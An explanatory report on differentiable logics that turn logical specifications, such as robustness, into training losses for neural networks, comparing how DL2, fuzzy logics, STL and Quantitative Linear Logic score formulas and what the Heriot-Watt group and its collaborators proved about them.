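# Differentiable logics for training neural networks: the work of the Heriot-Watt Lab for AI and Verification

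## How a logical specification becomes a training loss

A differentiable logic is a language for stating what a neural network should do, together with a rule that turns each statement into a loss function, which measures how badly the network does and is used to train it. Each statement, called a specification or property, is a logical sentence made of comparisons such as "≤" and words such as "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". *DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) presented one of the first such systems designed for machine learning. For the same purpose, other researchers used the much older fuzzy logics, whose truth values run from 0 to 1, or a scoring rule from control engineering. From 2022, a group around the Lab for AI and Verification at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh compared these translations, defined a common language for them and proved theorems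 about them.

### Networks, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of a small image, and returns another list, such as a score for each of ten things the image might show. Its output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the function, and training is the search for good values for these weights.

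The search starts from a data set of pairs (x, y), each an input and its desired output. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes the pairs as samples from some unknown function, which the network should approximate well wherever inputs are likely to occur. A data loss compares the network's output f(x) with y. For a numerical output it can be the squared error, (f(x) − y)². For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows very large as it approaches 0.

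The gradient of the loss tells, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step moves every weight a little the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights over the data, using the gradient of a loss. A verdict of "true" or "false" doesn't provide a useful gradient. If a small change to a weight leaves the verdict at "false", the gradient is zero and the weight isn't updated. A differentiable logic replaces the verdict with a number that changes as the network gets closer to satisfying the property.

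### Why fitting the data is not enough

Designers often know things about the right answer that no list of examples contains. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a benchmark built on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network takes five measurements of the two aircraft's positions and speeds and picks one of five advisories. The software's engineers wrote nine properties for it, one of which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network could match every recorded example and still give that advice at a combination of distance and angle that the examples don't include.

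The property that recurs most often in this literature is robustness. A network f is ε-δ-robust around an input x̂ if

for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

The formula says that for every input within ε of x̂, the network's output is within δ of its output at x̂. The double bars stand for a distance, and the papers mostly use the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image, the condition then covers every picture in which no pixel's value has changed by more than ε. These inputs fill a small cube around x̂. For a one-weight network f(x) = 0.7·x, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.07, so the network is robust for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, but not for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

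Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn robustness from the data alone, because the "for all" in this formula ranges over inputs that are not in the data set. Each training image is only one of the infinitely many points in the cube around it.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) measured this gap in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. They trained small networks on two image datasets, one of clothing and one of traffic signs, and then ran the verifier Marabou, a program that either proves a property of a trained network or finds an input that violates it (a counterexample). Marabou proved ε-δ-robustness for 0.5% of the test images on the accurate network trained only on the clothing data, and for none on the traffic-sign network.

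ε-δ-robustness does not require the network's output to be correct. A network that returns the same output for every image is perfectly robust but useless, and a network can be robust around an image that it misclassifies. Casadio and colleagues therefore distinguish ε-δ-robustness, which they call standard robustness, from classification robustness, which requires the correct class to keep the highest score throughout the cube. They also define Lipschitz robustness, which requires the output to move by at most a fixed multiple L of the distance the input moved. Lipschitz robustness implies ε-δ-robustness with δ = ε·L, but the converse does not hold.

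### The combined loss

To train on a property as well as on data, one adds the two losses together:

total loss = α·(data loss) + β·(logical loss)

The logical loss is the number the differentiable logic assigns to the property, with lower values being better. The training loss is the sum of the logical loss and the data loss, weighted by the constants α and β. Without the data loss, a useless network that gives the same output for every input would have the lowest loss.

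Suppose a network has one weight and computes f(x) = w·x. With the input x = 1 and the current weight w = 0.7, the output is 0.7. The target for this input in the data set is 0.8, and the data loss is the squared error. The specification is f(x) ≤ 0.5. DL2 scores a ≤ comparison by the size of the violation, or zero if there is none, so the logical loss is max(0.7 − 0.5, 0) = 0.2.

The gradient of the data loss is 2 × (0.7 − 0.8) × 1 = −0.2, so raising the weight would reduce the error. The gradient of the logical loss is +1, since each unit added to the weight adds a unit of violation. With α = β = 1, the gradients sum to 0.8, and a step of size 0.1 changes the weight to 0.7 − 0.08 = 0.62. This step reduces the violation from 0.2 to 0.12 but moves the output further from its target of 0.8.

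No weight can both fit the data and satisfy the property in this example. Further steps take w to 0.556, then 0.505, then 0.464. Below 0.5 the property holds and its gradient vanishes, so the data loss pushes w back up, and w ends up hovering around 0.5. With β = 0.2, the two gradients at w = 0.7 would instead be −0.2 and +0.2. They would cancel, leaving w at 0.7 and the property violated. Adding a logical loss therefore does not by itself guarantee that the trained network satisfies the property.

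Conflicts this severe arise when the data contradict the specification, as this made-up target does. Milder ones are common, and how the two losses are weighted matters in practice. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) leave the data loss unchanged and multiply the logical loss by a factor λ, set in proportion to the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, so that neither loss dominates. In the one-weight example that ratio is 0.2, the value at which training stalls. A real network has thousands of weights or more, and its two gradients will rarely point in exactly opposite directions, so some step usually reduces both losses.

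### "For all" properties and the worst input

The example checked the property at a single input. Robustness makes a demand on a whole cube of inputs, and a computer cannot add up the loss at infinitely many points. The standard way round this is to look for the input where the violation is greatest, because if the property holds there, it holds everywhere in the cube. Training then becomes a nested problem. In the form that Flinkow and colleagues use, it is to find the weights that minimise the average, over the data points x̂, of

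(data loss at x̂) + λ · (largest logical loss at any x within ε of x̂)

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the data point and repeatedly moves the input a small distance in the direction that raises the logical loss. If a step takes the input outside the cube, PGD moves it back to the edge. Training then holds that input fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights to lower the loss there.

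Suppose the one-weight network must satisfy f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x between 0.9 and 1.1. Since w is positive, the output grows with x, so the search ends at x = 1.1, where the output is 0.77 and the violation is 0.27. The logical gradient with respect to the weight is 1.1. Adding the data gradient of −0.2 gives 0.9, and the same step size as before moves the weight to 0.61 instead of 0.62.

The search is certain to find the worst input for this function, but not for a real network, because the loss can have many separate peaks and PGD climbs whichever one it starts near. PGD still does far better than random sampling. When Casadio and colleagues drew random inputs from the cubes around their images, robustness held at 100% of them, a figure they call deceptively high. Violations occupy such a small part of a space with hundreds of dimensions that random draws miss them.

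### Train, verify, retrain

Because PGD can miss violations, a network that passes a PGD attack may still break its specification, and only a verifier can prove that it doesn't. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the designers retrain the network with the property in the loss and try the proof again. Komendantskaya and her collaborators call this loop continuous verification.

In the clothing experiment of Casadio and colleagues, retraining on ε-δ-robustness raised the share of test images around which Marabou could prove that property from 0.5% to 65.8%. Retraining on the stricter Lipschitz property raised it to 100%, although Marabou could not prove the Lipschitz property itself around any image. On traffic signs, the corresponding figures were 24% and 97%. These networks had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

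The same experiment shows why the property used for training must be chosen carefully. Classification robustness requires the correct class to have the highest score. Finding the highest-scoring class is not a differentiable operation, so Fischer and colleagues trained on a substitute that requires the correct class's score to stay above a threshold such as 0.52. The substitute is the stronger condition, since a class with more than half of the probability must have the highest score. Yet training on it raised proven classification robustness on the clothing images only from 1.5% to 2%, while Lipschitz training, which targets a different property, reached 34%.

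Mismatches can also arise by accident when one person writes the loss by hand and another writes the query for the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues argue for a single language that compiles one specification to both. Komendantskaya's group and its partners develop the specification language Vehicle for this purpose.

### The people and the papers

A compiler of that kind needs a rule for every logical word, and these rules can be chosen in different ways. The worked example had a single comparison, but a specification such as "f(x) ≤ 0.5 and f(x) ≥ 0.2" has two, so the compiler must combine two scores into one. Existing logics do this differently. DL2, for instance, adds the violations, while the Gödel version of fuzzy logic keeps only the worse of the two scores.

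In 2022, Natalia Ślusarz, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Matthew Daggitt and Robert Stewart, all then at Heriot-Watt, wrote *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, a short paper for FoMLAS, a workshop on formal methods for systems that use machine learning. They asked which differentiable logics are possible, how the choice affects continuous verification, and what properties such a logic should have, judging by the loss functions it produces.

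Kathrin Stark, also at Heriot-Watt, joined them for the next paper, *Logic of Differentiable Logics*. It appeared in June 2023 at LPAR, a conference on logic and automated reasoning, and introduced LDL, a typed specification language to which the different translations can be applied.

Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and Stark then worked with Reynald Affeldt, of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and Alessandro Bruni, of the IT University of Copenhagen. The five presented *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) at the conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP). Coq is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. During this work, they found and fixed errors in earlier papers. They extended the study in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), by which time Coq had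 been renamed Rocq.

Two papers from May 2026 introduced a new logic called Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, by Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, presents the theory, and a paper by Flinkow and colleagues reports the training experiments. Komendantskaya is the only person who co-wrote both of these papers and the 2022 one. Matteo Capucci and Robert Atkey are at the University of Strathclyde, and Thomas Flinkow and Rosemary Monahan are at Maynooth University in Ireland.

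The original group has partly dispersed. Komendantskaya is now a professor at Heriot-Watt and the University of Southampton, and Daggitt has moved to the University of Western Australia. Ślusarz wrote a doctoral thesis at Heriot-Watt on a unifying framework for differentiable logics and is now a research associate at the University of Manchester, working on formal methods for autonomous robots. Heriot-Watt University lists Stark and Stewart among its staff.

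UK public money paid for much of this work. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded *AI Secure and Explainable by Construction* (AISEC), which the Heriot-Watt lab led with the universities of Edinburgh and Strathclyde. The project ran from September 2020 to May 2025, according to Komendantskaya's grants page at Heriot-Watt, *My Research interests*. The LDL paper acknowledges support from AISEC and from an EPSRC doctoral scholarship for Ślusarz. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded QLL. Its £59 million programme *Safeguarded AI* includes a project by Komendantskaya and Atkey on quantitative logic as a foundation for verified machine learning. That grant began in September 2024, with an end date of 31 August 2026.

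## How DL2, fuzzy logics, STL and QLL score a formula

Suppose a network outputs 0.7 and 0.6, and the specification requires both to be at most 0.5. The outputs exceed the limit by 0.2 and 0.1. To compute a single score, a differentiable logic uses its rule for "≤" to give each comparison a number and its rule for "and" to combine the two numbers. The logics differ in both rules and in which numbers count as true.

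### DL2: adding up the violations

DL2 scores run from 0 to infinity. A score of 0 means true, and larger numbers mean greater violation. If A and B are the scores of two formulas, the rules are:

- a ≤ b scores max(a − b, 0)
- a ≠ b scores a positive constant ξ if a = b, and 0 otherwise
- "A and B" scores A + B
- "A or B" scores A × B

The example therefore scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. With "or" in place of "and", it would score 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A product is zero exactly when one of its factors is zero, so an "or" counts as true whenever one of its parts does.

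DL2 has no general rule for "not" because of its range. Such a rule would have to turn 0 into a positive number and every positive number, however small, into 0. No continuous function does this, and a function that jumps at 0 and is flat elsewhere provides no gradient for training. DL2 instead moves each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison. "Not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a", which DL2 scores as "b ≤ a and b ≠ a". Slusarz and colleagues point out that this loses little expressive power, because every comparison has an opposite that DL2 can score.

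Ślusarz and colleagues reverse DL2's sign in the LPAR paper, so its scores run from −∞ to 0 and higher scores are better, as in fuzzy logic. The figures below keep the original sign.

### Fuzzy logics: degrees of truth

In fuzzy logics, 1 means completely true and 0 completely false. Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen surveyed their operators as possible loss functions in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2022), and the Heriot-Watt group took four versions from that survey:

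| Version | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(A, B) | max(A, B) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(A + B − 1, 0) | min(A + B, 1) |
| Yager, with r ≥ 1 | max(1 − ((1 − A)^r + (1 − B)^r)^(1/r), 0) | min((A^r + B^r)^(1/r), 1) |
| Product | A × B | A + B − A × B |

Yager's version is the same as Łukasiewicz's at r = 1 and approaches Gödel's as r grows. In the 2022 and 2023 papers, "not A" scores 1 − A in all four versions. In their 2026 paper, Affeldt and colleagues instead score "not A" in the Gödel and product versions as 1 if A is 0, and as 0 otherwise. This is the standard choice in the algebra of these logics, but the score jumps between 1 and 0 and gives no gradient.

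Traditional fuzzy logic starts from truth values and has no rule for "≤". The 2022 paper assumed that something else supplied the truth value of each comparison. The LPAR paper added a rule that amounts to 1 − tanh(violation), where tanh maps violations from 0 to infinity into the range from 0 to 1. The violations of 0.2 and 0.1 become truth values of 0.803 and 0.900, and "and" then gives 0.803 in Gödel's version, 0.723 in the product version and 0.703 in Łukasiewicz's. Subtracting the score from 1 turns it into a loss. However, the worst violations produce the weakest gradients, because the slope of tanh falls from 1 near zero to about 0.01 at a violation of 3.

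In 2024 Affeldt and colleagues changed the rule to 1 − (a − b)/(a + b), cut off at 0 and 1. Under this rule, an output of 0.7 against a limit of 0.5 scores 0.833, while an output of 100.2 against a limit of 100 scores 0.999, although both exceed the limit by 0.2. Because the rule changed, truth values from the two papers are not comparable.

### STL: a weighted average

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for statements about how a signal behaves over time, such as "the robot reaches the door within ten seconds". Control engineers had ways of scoring how well a system meets such a statement. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) examined these scores as rewards for learning algorithms and proposed a new class of scores designed to speed up learning. Varnai and Dimarogonas first listed the properties they wanted, then defined an "and" operator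 with those properties. The Heriot-Watt group uses this operator without the temporal part of STL.

STL scores can be any real number. Positive means true and negative means false. The comparison a ≤ b scores b − a, so a condition that holds earns its margin, and "not" flips the sign. The "and" takes any number of parts at once. Let m be the lowest of the scores a₁, a₂, … and let dᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m. The score of the whole is

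- if m < 0: Σ m·e^(dᵢ)·e^(ν·dᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(ν·dᵢ)
- if m > 0: Σ aᵢ·e^(−ν·dᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(−ν·dᵢ)
- if m = 0: 0

The first two lines are weighted averages in which the worst part has weight 1 and better parts have less. The positive constant ν controls how quickly the weight drops, and Affeldt and colleagues proved in 2026 that the "and" approaches the minimum as ν grows. The first line averages m·e^(dᵢ), which is negative for every part, so a condition that holds comfortably cannot cancel out a violation elsewhere. In the example the parts are −0.2 and −0.1. With ν = 1 their weights are 1 and 0.607, the averaged quantities are −0.2 and −0.121, and the result is −0.170. (The 2022 paper prints m where the second line has aᵢ, which would reduce that line to m. The later papers have aᵢ.)

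The special case m = 0 causes problems in practice. One way to write classification robustness is to require that the correct class score at least as high as every class, including itself. Comparing the class with itself always gives 0, so the whole "and" can never score above 0, which is why Flinkow and colleagues could not use this formula with STL.

### QLL: a smooth maximum

QLL also uses the whole number line, but lower is better, as with a loss. A score of 0 or below counts as true. A comparison scores a − b, "not" flips the sign, and the other two rules are

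- "A and B" scores (1/p)·log(e^(pA) + e^(pB))
- "A or B" scores −(1/p)·log(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB))

These "log-sum-exp" formulas are smooth versions of the maximum and minimum. Flinkow and colleagues call p the hardness, and as it grows the formulas approach max and min. With p = 10, the example scores 0.231, slightly more than its larger violation.

The components of this "and"'s gradient always add up to 1, and each part's share is e^(pA) divided by the sum of the exponentials. In the example, the larger violation gets 73% and the smaller gets 27%. QLL has a second "and", plain addition, but Flinkow and colleagues train with the log-sum-exp one.

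### The same formula in every logic

The last column of this table shows what happens when the second output falls to 0.5, which repairs the smaller violation.

| Logic | Range | Counts as true | Violations 0.2 and 0.1 | Violations 0.2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 to ∞ | 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Gödel | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.703 | 0.803 |
| Yager, r = 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.779 | 0.803 |
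| Product | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.723 | 0.803 |
| STL, ν = 1 | −∞ to ∞ | above 0 | −0.170 | −0.166 |
| QLL, p = 10 | −∞ to ∞ | 0 or below | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Gödel's score does not move, because the minimum depends only on the worst part. All the others improve, though STL's only slightly.

In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the gradient vanishes once a formula is true, whereas STL and QLL have unbounded ranges and their scores keep improving as the margin widens. Flinkow and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the search for the worst input needs a gradient even when it starts from a point where the property holds. In 2022, Slusarz and colleagues worried that an unbounded STL score could outweigh the data loss unless it was rescaled. The factor λ does that rescaling in the QLL experiments.

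### Properties of "and"

Varnai and Dimarogonas's list of desirable properties became the basis for comparing the logics. They introduced one of these properties themselves, shadow-lifting, which means that the score of an "and" should improve when one of its parts improves. The derivative of the whole score with respect to each part should therefore be positive. Ordinary logic lacks this property, since "false and false" stays false when one part becomes true.

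An "and" is idempotent if "A and A" scores the same as A, so that writing a condition twice does not change its influence on training. It is associative if "(A and B) and C" scores the same as "A and (B and C)", and commutative if the order of the parts does not matter. Scale invariance means that multiplying every part by a positive number α multiplies the whole by α. (Both papers print "α ≤ 0", evidently a slip, since a negative α would turn a minimum into a maximum.)

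The following table combines the comparisons from the 2022 workshop paper and the 2023 LPAR paper.

| Property | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Yager | Product | STL | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-lifting | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Idempotence | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Associativity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Commutativity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
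| Scale invariance | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Score lies between worst and best part (2022 only) | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Weak smoothness (2023 only) | no | no | no | yes* | yes | yes* |
| "For all" can move inside "and" (2023 only) | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Soundness (2023 only) | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

\* For "and" and "or", but not for formulas with comparisons.

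The five rows the papers share are identical. The row that the LPAR paper dropped contains an error. The product version should have a "no" there, because the product of 0.803 and 0.900 is 0.723, which is lower than either. Weak smoothness requires a continuous score whose gradient is also continuous wherever one part is strictly the worst. Gödel's minimum meets that definition, so its "no" is doubtful too. In the last row, Affeldt and colleagues changed STL's entry to "yes" in 2024, for formulas without "not".

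Łukasiewicz gets a "no" for shadow-lifting because it fails at larger violations than those in the example, where its score did move. Two violations of 0.6 have truth values of 0.463 each. These add up to less than 1, so the "and" scores 0, and small improvements to either part leave it at 0.

### Why no "and" has all three

No column of the table has a "yes" for all three of idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas stated that having all three is impossible, and a short argument shows why.

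Let C(x, y) be the score of an "and" whose parts score x and y. Suppose C is differentiable at a point (c, c), where both parts have the same score, and let g₁ and g₂ be its partial derivatives there with respect to x and y.

Idempotence means that C(c, c) = c for every c. Raising both parts by the same tiny amount must therefore raise the score by that amount, so g₁ + g₂ = 1.

Associativity means that C(C(x, y), z) = C(x, C(y, z)). When y and z stay at c and x varies around c, x passes through C twice on the left, both times at the point (c, c) because C(c, c) = c. The left side therefore rises at the rate g₁². On the right, C(y, z) is c, so the right side rises at the rate g₁. The two sides are equal, so g₁² = g₁, and g₁ is either 0 or 1. If it is 1, then g₂ is 0. Either way, one of the parts has no effect on the score, which contradicts shadow-lifting.

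The LPAR paper says that Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof of this result "fails within LDL", without explaining how, and leaves the claim as a conjecture. Both papers by Affeldt and colleagues, and the one by Flinkow and colleagues, accept the result as proved. The LPAR paper's objection does not affect the argument above, which needs only a two-part "and" that has a derivative where its parts are equal.

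Every logic therefore lacks at least one of these properties. Gödel's version lacks shadow-lifting. DL2, the product version and QLL lack idempotence, and Łukasiewicz's and Yager's versions lack both. In DL2, stating a condition twice doubles its penalty and its gradient, so a redundant line in a specification changes the training.

STL's "and" is not associative, so the score depends on how the conditions are grouped. With ν = 1, three conditions that score −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 get −0.157 when the "and" takes them all at once. Combining the first two first gives −0.147, and combining the last two first gives −0.170. This is why STL's "and" takes a whole list of conditions.

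In 2024 Affeldt and colleagues considered soundness and shadow-lifting the essential properties, which counts against the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager fuzzy logics. They suggested that DL2 could be ideal for a specification language that avoids "not" and treats "A and A" as different from A.

### How much shadow-lifting guarantees

The papers differ on where shadow-lifting must hold. The 2022 and 2023 definitions require a positive derivative with respect to every part whose score isn't zero, whatever the other parts are. Flinkow and colleagues require the score to be strictly increasing in every part. The 2024 definition of Affeldt and colleagues applies only where all the parts are equal. STL satisfies this definition, with a derivative of 1/n at those points for n parts.

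Elsewhere, a calculation from the STL formula shows that the score can fall as a part improves. Take two parts, −0.2 and x, with ν = 1:

| x | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the "and" | −0.200 | −0.170 | −0.166 | −0.179 | close to −0.200 |

The score peaks at about x = −0.024, just before the second condition starts to hold, and then falls. Changing ν does not remove the problem, because the score starts at −0.2 when the parts are equal and returns towards −0.2 as x grows. The score can also fall when both conditions hold. With parts 0.2 and x, it drops from 0.254 at x = 0.4 to 0.248 at x = 0.6.

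STL therefore satisfies the 2024 definition but not the earlier ones, although both earlier tables mark it "yes". Flinkow and colleagues also list it as shadow-lifting, but they note that its gradients point in slightly different directions from those of the maximum. The effect on training is probably modest, since at x = 0.2 the gradient pushing the second condition the wrong way is 0.075, while the one improving the first is 0.82. DL2 and QLL have no region where this happens, and the product version fails only where another part scores exactly 0.

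### Repetition in QLL

QLL's failure of idempotence is mild. Putting A = B into the formula for "and" gives

"A and A" = A + log(2)/p

The extra amount is 0.069 with p = 10 and 0.139 with p = 5, the value in Flinkow and colleagues' main results. Because this amount is constant, repeating a whole formula doesn't change its gradient, whereas in DL2 it does. But repeating one part of a longer "and" gives that part more weight.

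The constant matters near the boundary between true and false. A condition that holds with a margin of 0.05 scores −0.05, which counts as true, but with p = 10, joining it to itself with "and" gives +0.019, which counts as false. The shift grows with the number of parts, and ten equal parts add log(10)/p, or 0.230. Because the smooth maximum is never below the true maximum, if an "and" of comparisons scores 0 or less, all of them hold.

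"Or" errs in the other direction. With p = 10, two conditions that are each over the limit by 0.05 give an "or" score of −0.019, which counts as true although neither condition holds. Flinkow and colleagues' theorem linking QLL scores to ordinary truth therefore uses the exact maximum and minimum, which the smooth versions used in training approach as p goes to infinity.

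## One language for all the logics, and what has been proved about them

A robustness specification contains a "for all" over inputs, comparisons between vectors of pixels, and the network itself. In 2023 no differentiable logic had a formal language that covered all of this. Fischer and colleagues trained networks for robustness with DL2, but handled the "for all" outside the logic, by searching for the worst input. Varnai and Dimarogonas's STL rule has no quantifiers (the words "for all" and "there exists"). Van Krieken and colleagues had given fuzzy logics quantifiers over finite sets, but the "for all" in robustness covers a cube around an image, which contains infinitely many points. Ślusarz and colleagues designed LDL to provide the missing language.

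### Robustness written in LDL

Every expression in LDL has a type. Real is the type of numbers, and Bool is the type of formulas. Vec n is the type of vectors with n entries, and Index n is the type of positions in such a vector. A network that sorts 784-pixel images into ten classes has type Vec 784 → Vec 10. Because the types include lengths, a type checker can reject, before training starts, a specification that refers to pixel 800.

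Robustness takes two definitions, in which v!i stands for entry i of the vector v:

bounded v u a = for all i : Index 784, −a ≤ v!i − u!i and v!i − u!i ≤ a

robust ε δ x̂ = for all x : Vec 784, bounded x x̂ ε ⇒ bounded (f x) (f x̂) δ

Apart from notation, this is how the 2023 paper prints them, including a small mistake. The second line applies "bounded" to the network's outputs, which have ten entries in the paper's example, so it would not type-check in LDL. A correct version needs a separate "bounded" for vectors of length ten.

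Numbers, vectors, look-ups and function calls mean the same thing in every logic. The chosen logic determines the range of scores for Bool and the rules for comparisons, "and", "or" and "not". Switching from DL2 to Gödel's version therefore doesn't change the specification.

DL2's loss for this property is easiest to see with one input and one output. Let d = x − x̂ and e = f(x) − f(x̂). DL2 treats "A ⇒ B" as "(not A) or B", and moving the "not" inwards turns the premise into "d < −ε or d > ε". Strictly inside the cube, that scores (ε + d)(ε − d). The conclusion scores max(|e| − δ, 0), and "or" multiplies the two:

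loss = (ε² − d²) · max(|e| − δ, 0)

(The version printed in 2023 appears to contain slips: it does not negate the premise, and it reverses one subtraction.)

If f(x) = 3x, x̂ = 0, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, then at x = 0.09 the output has moved by 0.27, which is 0.07 too far, but the loss is only 0.0019 × 0.07, or about 0.00013. For an image of 784 pixels, the loss has a factor like 0.0019 for each pixel. None is larger than 0.01, so their product is at most 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁸, which a computer rounds to zero.

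Practical training avoids the problem. As Affeldt and colleagues describe it, training uses the premise only to limit the search for the worst input, and scores only the conclusion. The loss at x = 0.09 is then 0.07.

### "For all" as a worst case

LDL treats a "for all" over a finite type as a repeated "and", so "for all i : Index 784" joins 784 formulas. When the variable is a real number or a vector, Ślusarz and colleagues attach a probability distribution to it and define the score as a "minimised expected value". They minimise because higher scores are better in their version of DL2. This report uses DL2's original sign convention, in which the worst input has the largest violation.

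An ordinary expected value would average the violation over all perturbations, so it could be small even when the violation is large in a small region. With f(x) = 3x and the same ε and δ, the violation is zero until |x| reaches 0.067 and then rises to its maximum of 0.1 at the edges. Its mean over uniformly distributed perturbations is about 0.017.

The minimised expected value is supposed to avoid this by looking only near the worst input x\*. If g is the score and p the probability density, the printed definition is

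limit, as γ → 0, of the integral of p(x)·g(x) over all x within γ of x\*

This does not work as printed. For any bounded score and density, the integral tends to 0 because the ball it covers shrinks to nothing. In the example, p is 5 between −0.1 and 0.1, and x\* can be 0.1. The integral is 0.00425 for γ = 0.01 and 0.00049 for γ = 0.001. Every "for all" would score 0, which means true in DL2 and completely false in the fuzzy logics.

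Dividing the integral by the probability of the ball repairs the definition. The two values become 0.085 and 0.0985, and the limit is 0.1, which is correct. In general, the repaired limit equals the worst score if the score is continuous at x\* and every ball around x\* has positive probability.

But then the expected value adds very little. Ślusarz and colleagues considered defining "for all" as the minimum but decided against it, arguing that this would not generalise DL2's implementation. The repaired definition agrees with the minimum under the conditions just given, and the distribution only determines which inputs count. The proofs in the 2023 paper already treat "for all" as a minimum, so the repair does not affect them.

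The later machine-checked work leaves out quantifiers, so it does not test this definition. In 2026 Affeldt and colleagues still called quantifiers for such logics a long-standing open problem, but close to a solution. They pointed to Capucci's work on quantifiers and to a project with Jairo Marulanda-Giraldo to formalise them in Rocq.

In ordinary logic, "for all x, A and B" is equivalent to "(for all x, A) and (for all x, B)". This equivalence fails for most versions of "and", even when "for all" is a plain minimum. For example, if x ranges from 0 to 1, A is "x ≤ 0" and B is "x ≥ 1", then the violations in DL2 are x for A and 1 − x for B. DL2's "and" adds them, which gives 1 at every input, so the first formula scores 1. Taken separately, A and B each have a worst violation of 1, so the second formula scores 2.

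The difference arises because A and B are worst at different inputs, and DL2 adds up both worst cases. Gödel's "and" keeps only the lower score, and minimums can be taken in any order, so both formulas get the same score. Among the six logics that Ślusarz and colleagues compared, only Gödel's has this property. In DL2 the two formulas differ only in the size of the loss, since one scores 0 exactly when the other does.

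### When a perfect score means a true formula

A basic question is whether the specification holds when training reaches the best possible score. For formulas without quantifiers, one can compare the score with an ordinary truth table. This method doesn't work for quantifiers over real numbers, so Ślusarz and colleagues compared scores with provability in LJ, Gerhard Gentzen's system of rules for intuitionistic logic, which is stricter than classical logic and does not accept "A or not A" as a general law. They added a rule to LJ that settles comparisons between numbers by calculation.

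They call a logic sound if every formula with the top score is provable in LJ, and complete if every provable formula has the top score. They report that DL2 and the Gödel and product fuzzy logics are sound, but the Łukasiewicz and Yager fuzzy logics are not.

Łukasiewicz's "or" can make a false specification count as completely true, because it adds the two truth values and cuts the sum off at 1. If A is 0.6 and B is 0.5, "A or B" gets a truth value of 1 although neither part does. With the outputs of 0.7 and 0.6 and the limit of 0.5 from the previous section, the specification "at least one output is at most 0.5" is false. Its parts have truth values of 0.803 and 0.900, so Łukasiewicz's version gives it a truth value of 1, as does Yager's with r = 2. An appendix to the 2023 paper still calls both versions sound for a restricted syntax. In Łukasiewicz's case, the restriction is to leave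 out either "not" or "implies", but this counterexample uses neither.

Completeness fails for all the fuzzy logics, because a false comparison can still have a truth value above 0. For example, "not (5 ≤ 3)" is provable in LJ, but the 2023 paper gives 5 ≤ 3 a truth value of 0.75, so its negation gets only 0.25 instead of 1. Those figures fit the comparison rule the group adopted in 2024. The tanh rule printed in the 2023 paper gives 0.036 for the comparison and 0.964 for its negation, which is still less than 1.

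The printed soundness proofs are weak in the "for all" case. They infer that a formula has a single LJ proof with x left as a free variable because it has the top score at every value of x. But separate proofs for each of infinitely many values don't automatically combine into one.

STL posed a different problem because it has no obvious top score. If only +∞ counts as true, then 3 ≤ 5, which scores 2, does not count as true, and a soundness theorem covers no comparisons. If every score from 0 upwards counts as true, then 3 = 3 scores 0 and is true. But "not" only flips the sign, so "not (3 = 3)" also scores 0 and is true. Ślusarz and colleagues concluded that STL was neither sound nor complete.

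### What the proof assistant corrected

In their 2024 Coq formalisation, Affeldt and colleagues simplified the question by removing quantifiers from the language and comparing scores with ordinary truth values. Under their definition, a formula with the score for "true" must be true, and a formula with the score for "false" must be false.

This led to the first soundness proof for any part of STL. They kept the convention that scores of 0 or more are true, and removed "not". A comparison then scores at least 0 exactly when it holds, and an "and" scores at least 0 exactly when all its parts do. Since every score is either negative or at least 0, true formulas score at least 0 and false ones score below 0.

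The work also exposed mistakes in the group's own earlier proofs. They had argued that Yager's version was sound by analogy with the other fuzzy logics, overlooking that it includes Łukasiewicz's as a special case. They had also assumed that their fuzzy comparisons always score between 0 and 1, which Coq required them to prove.

As printed, the 2024 comparison rule divides a − b by a + b. For −1 ≤ −3 that fraction is negative, so this false comparison gets a perfect score. Writing |a + b| in the denominator fixes the problem. The Coq code presumably does something similar, since the soundness theorem would otherwise be false.

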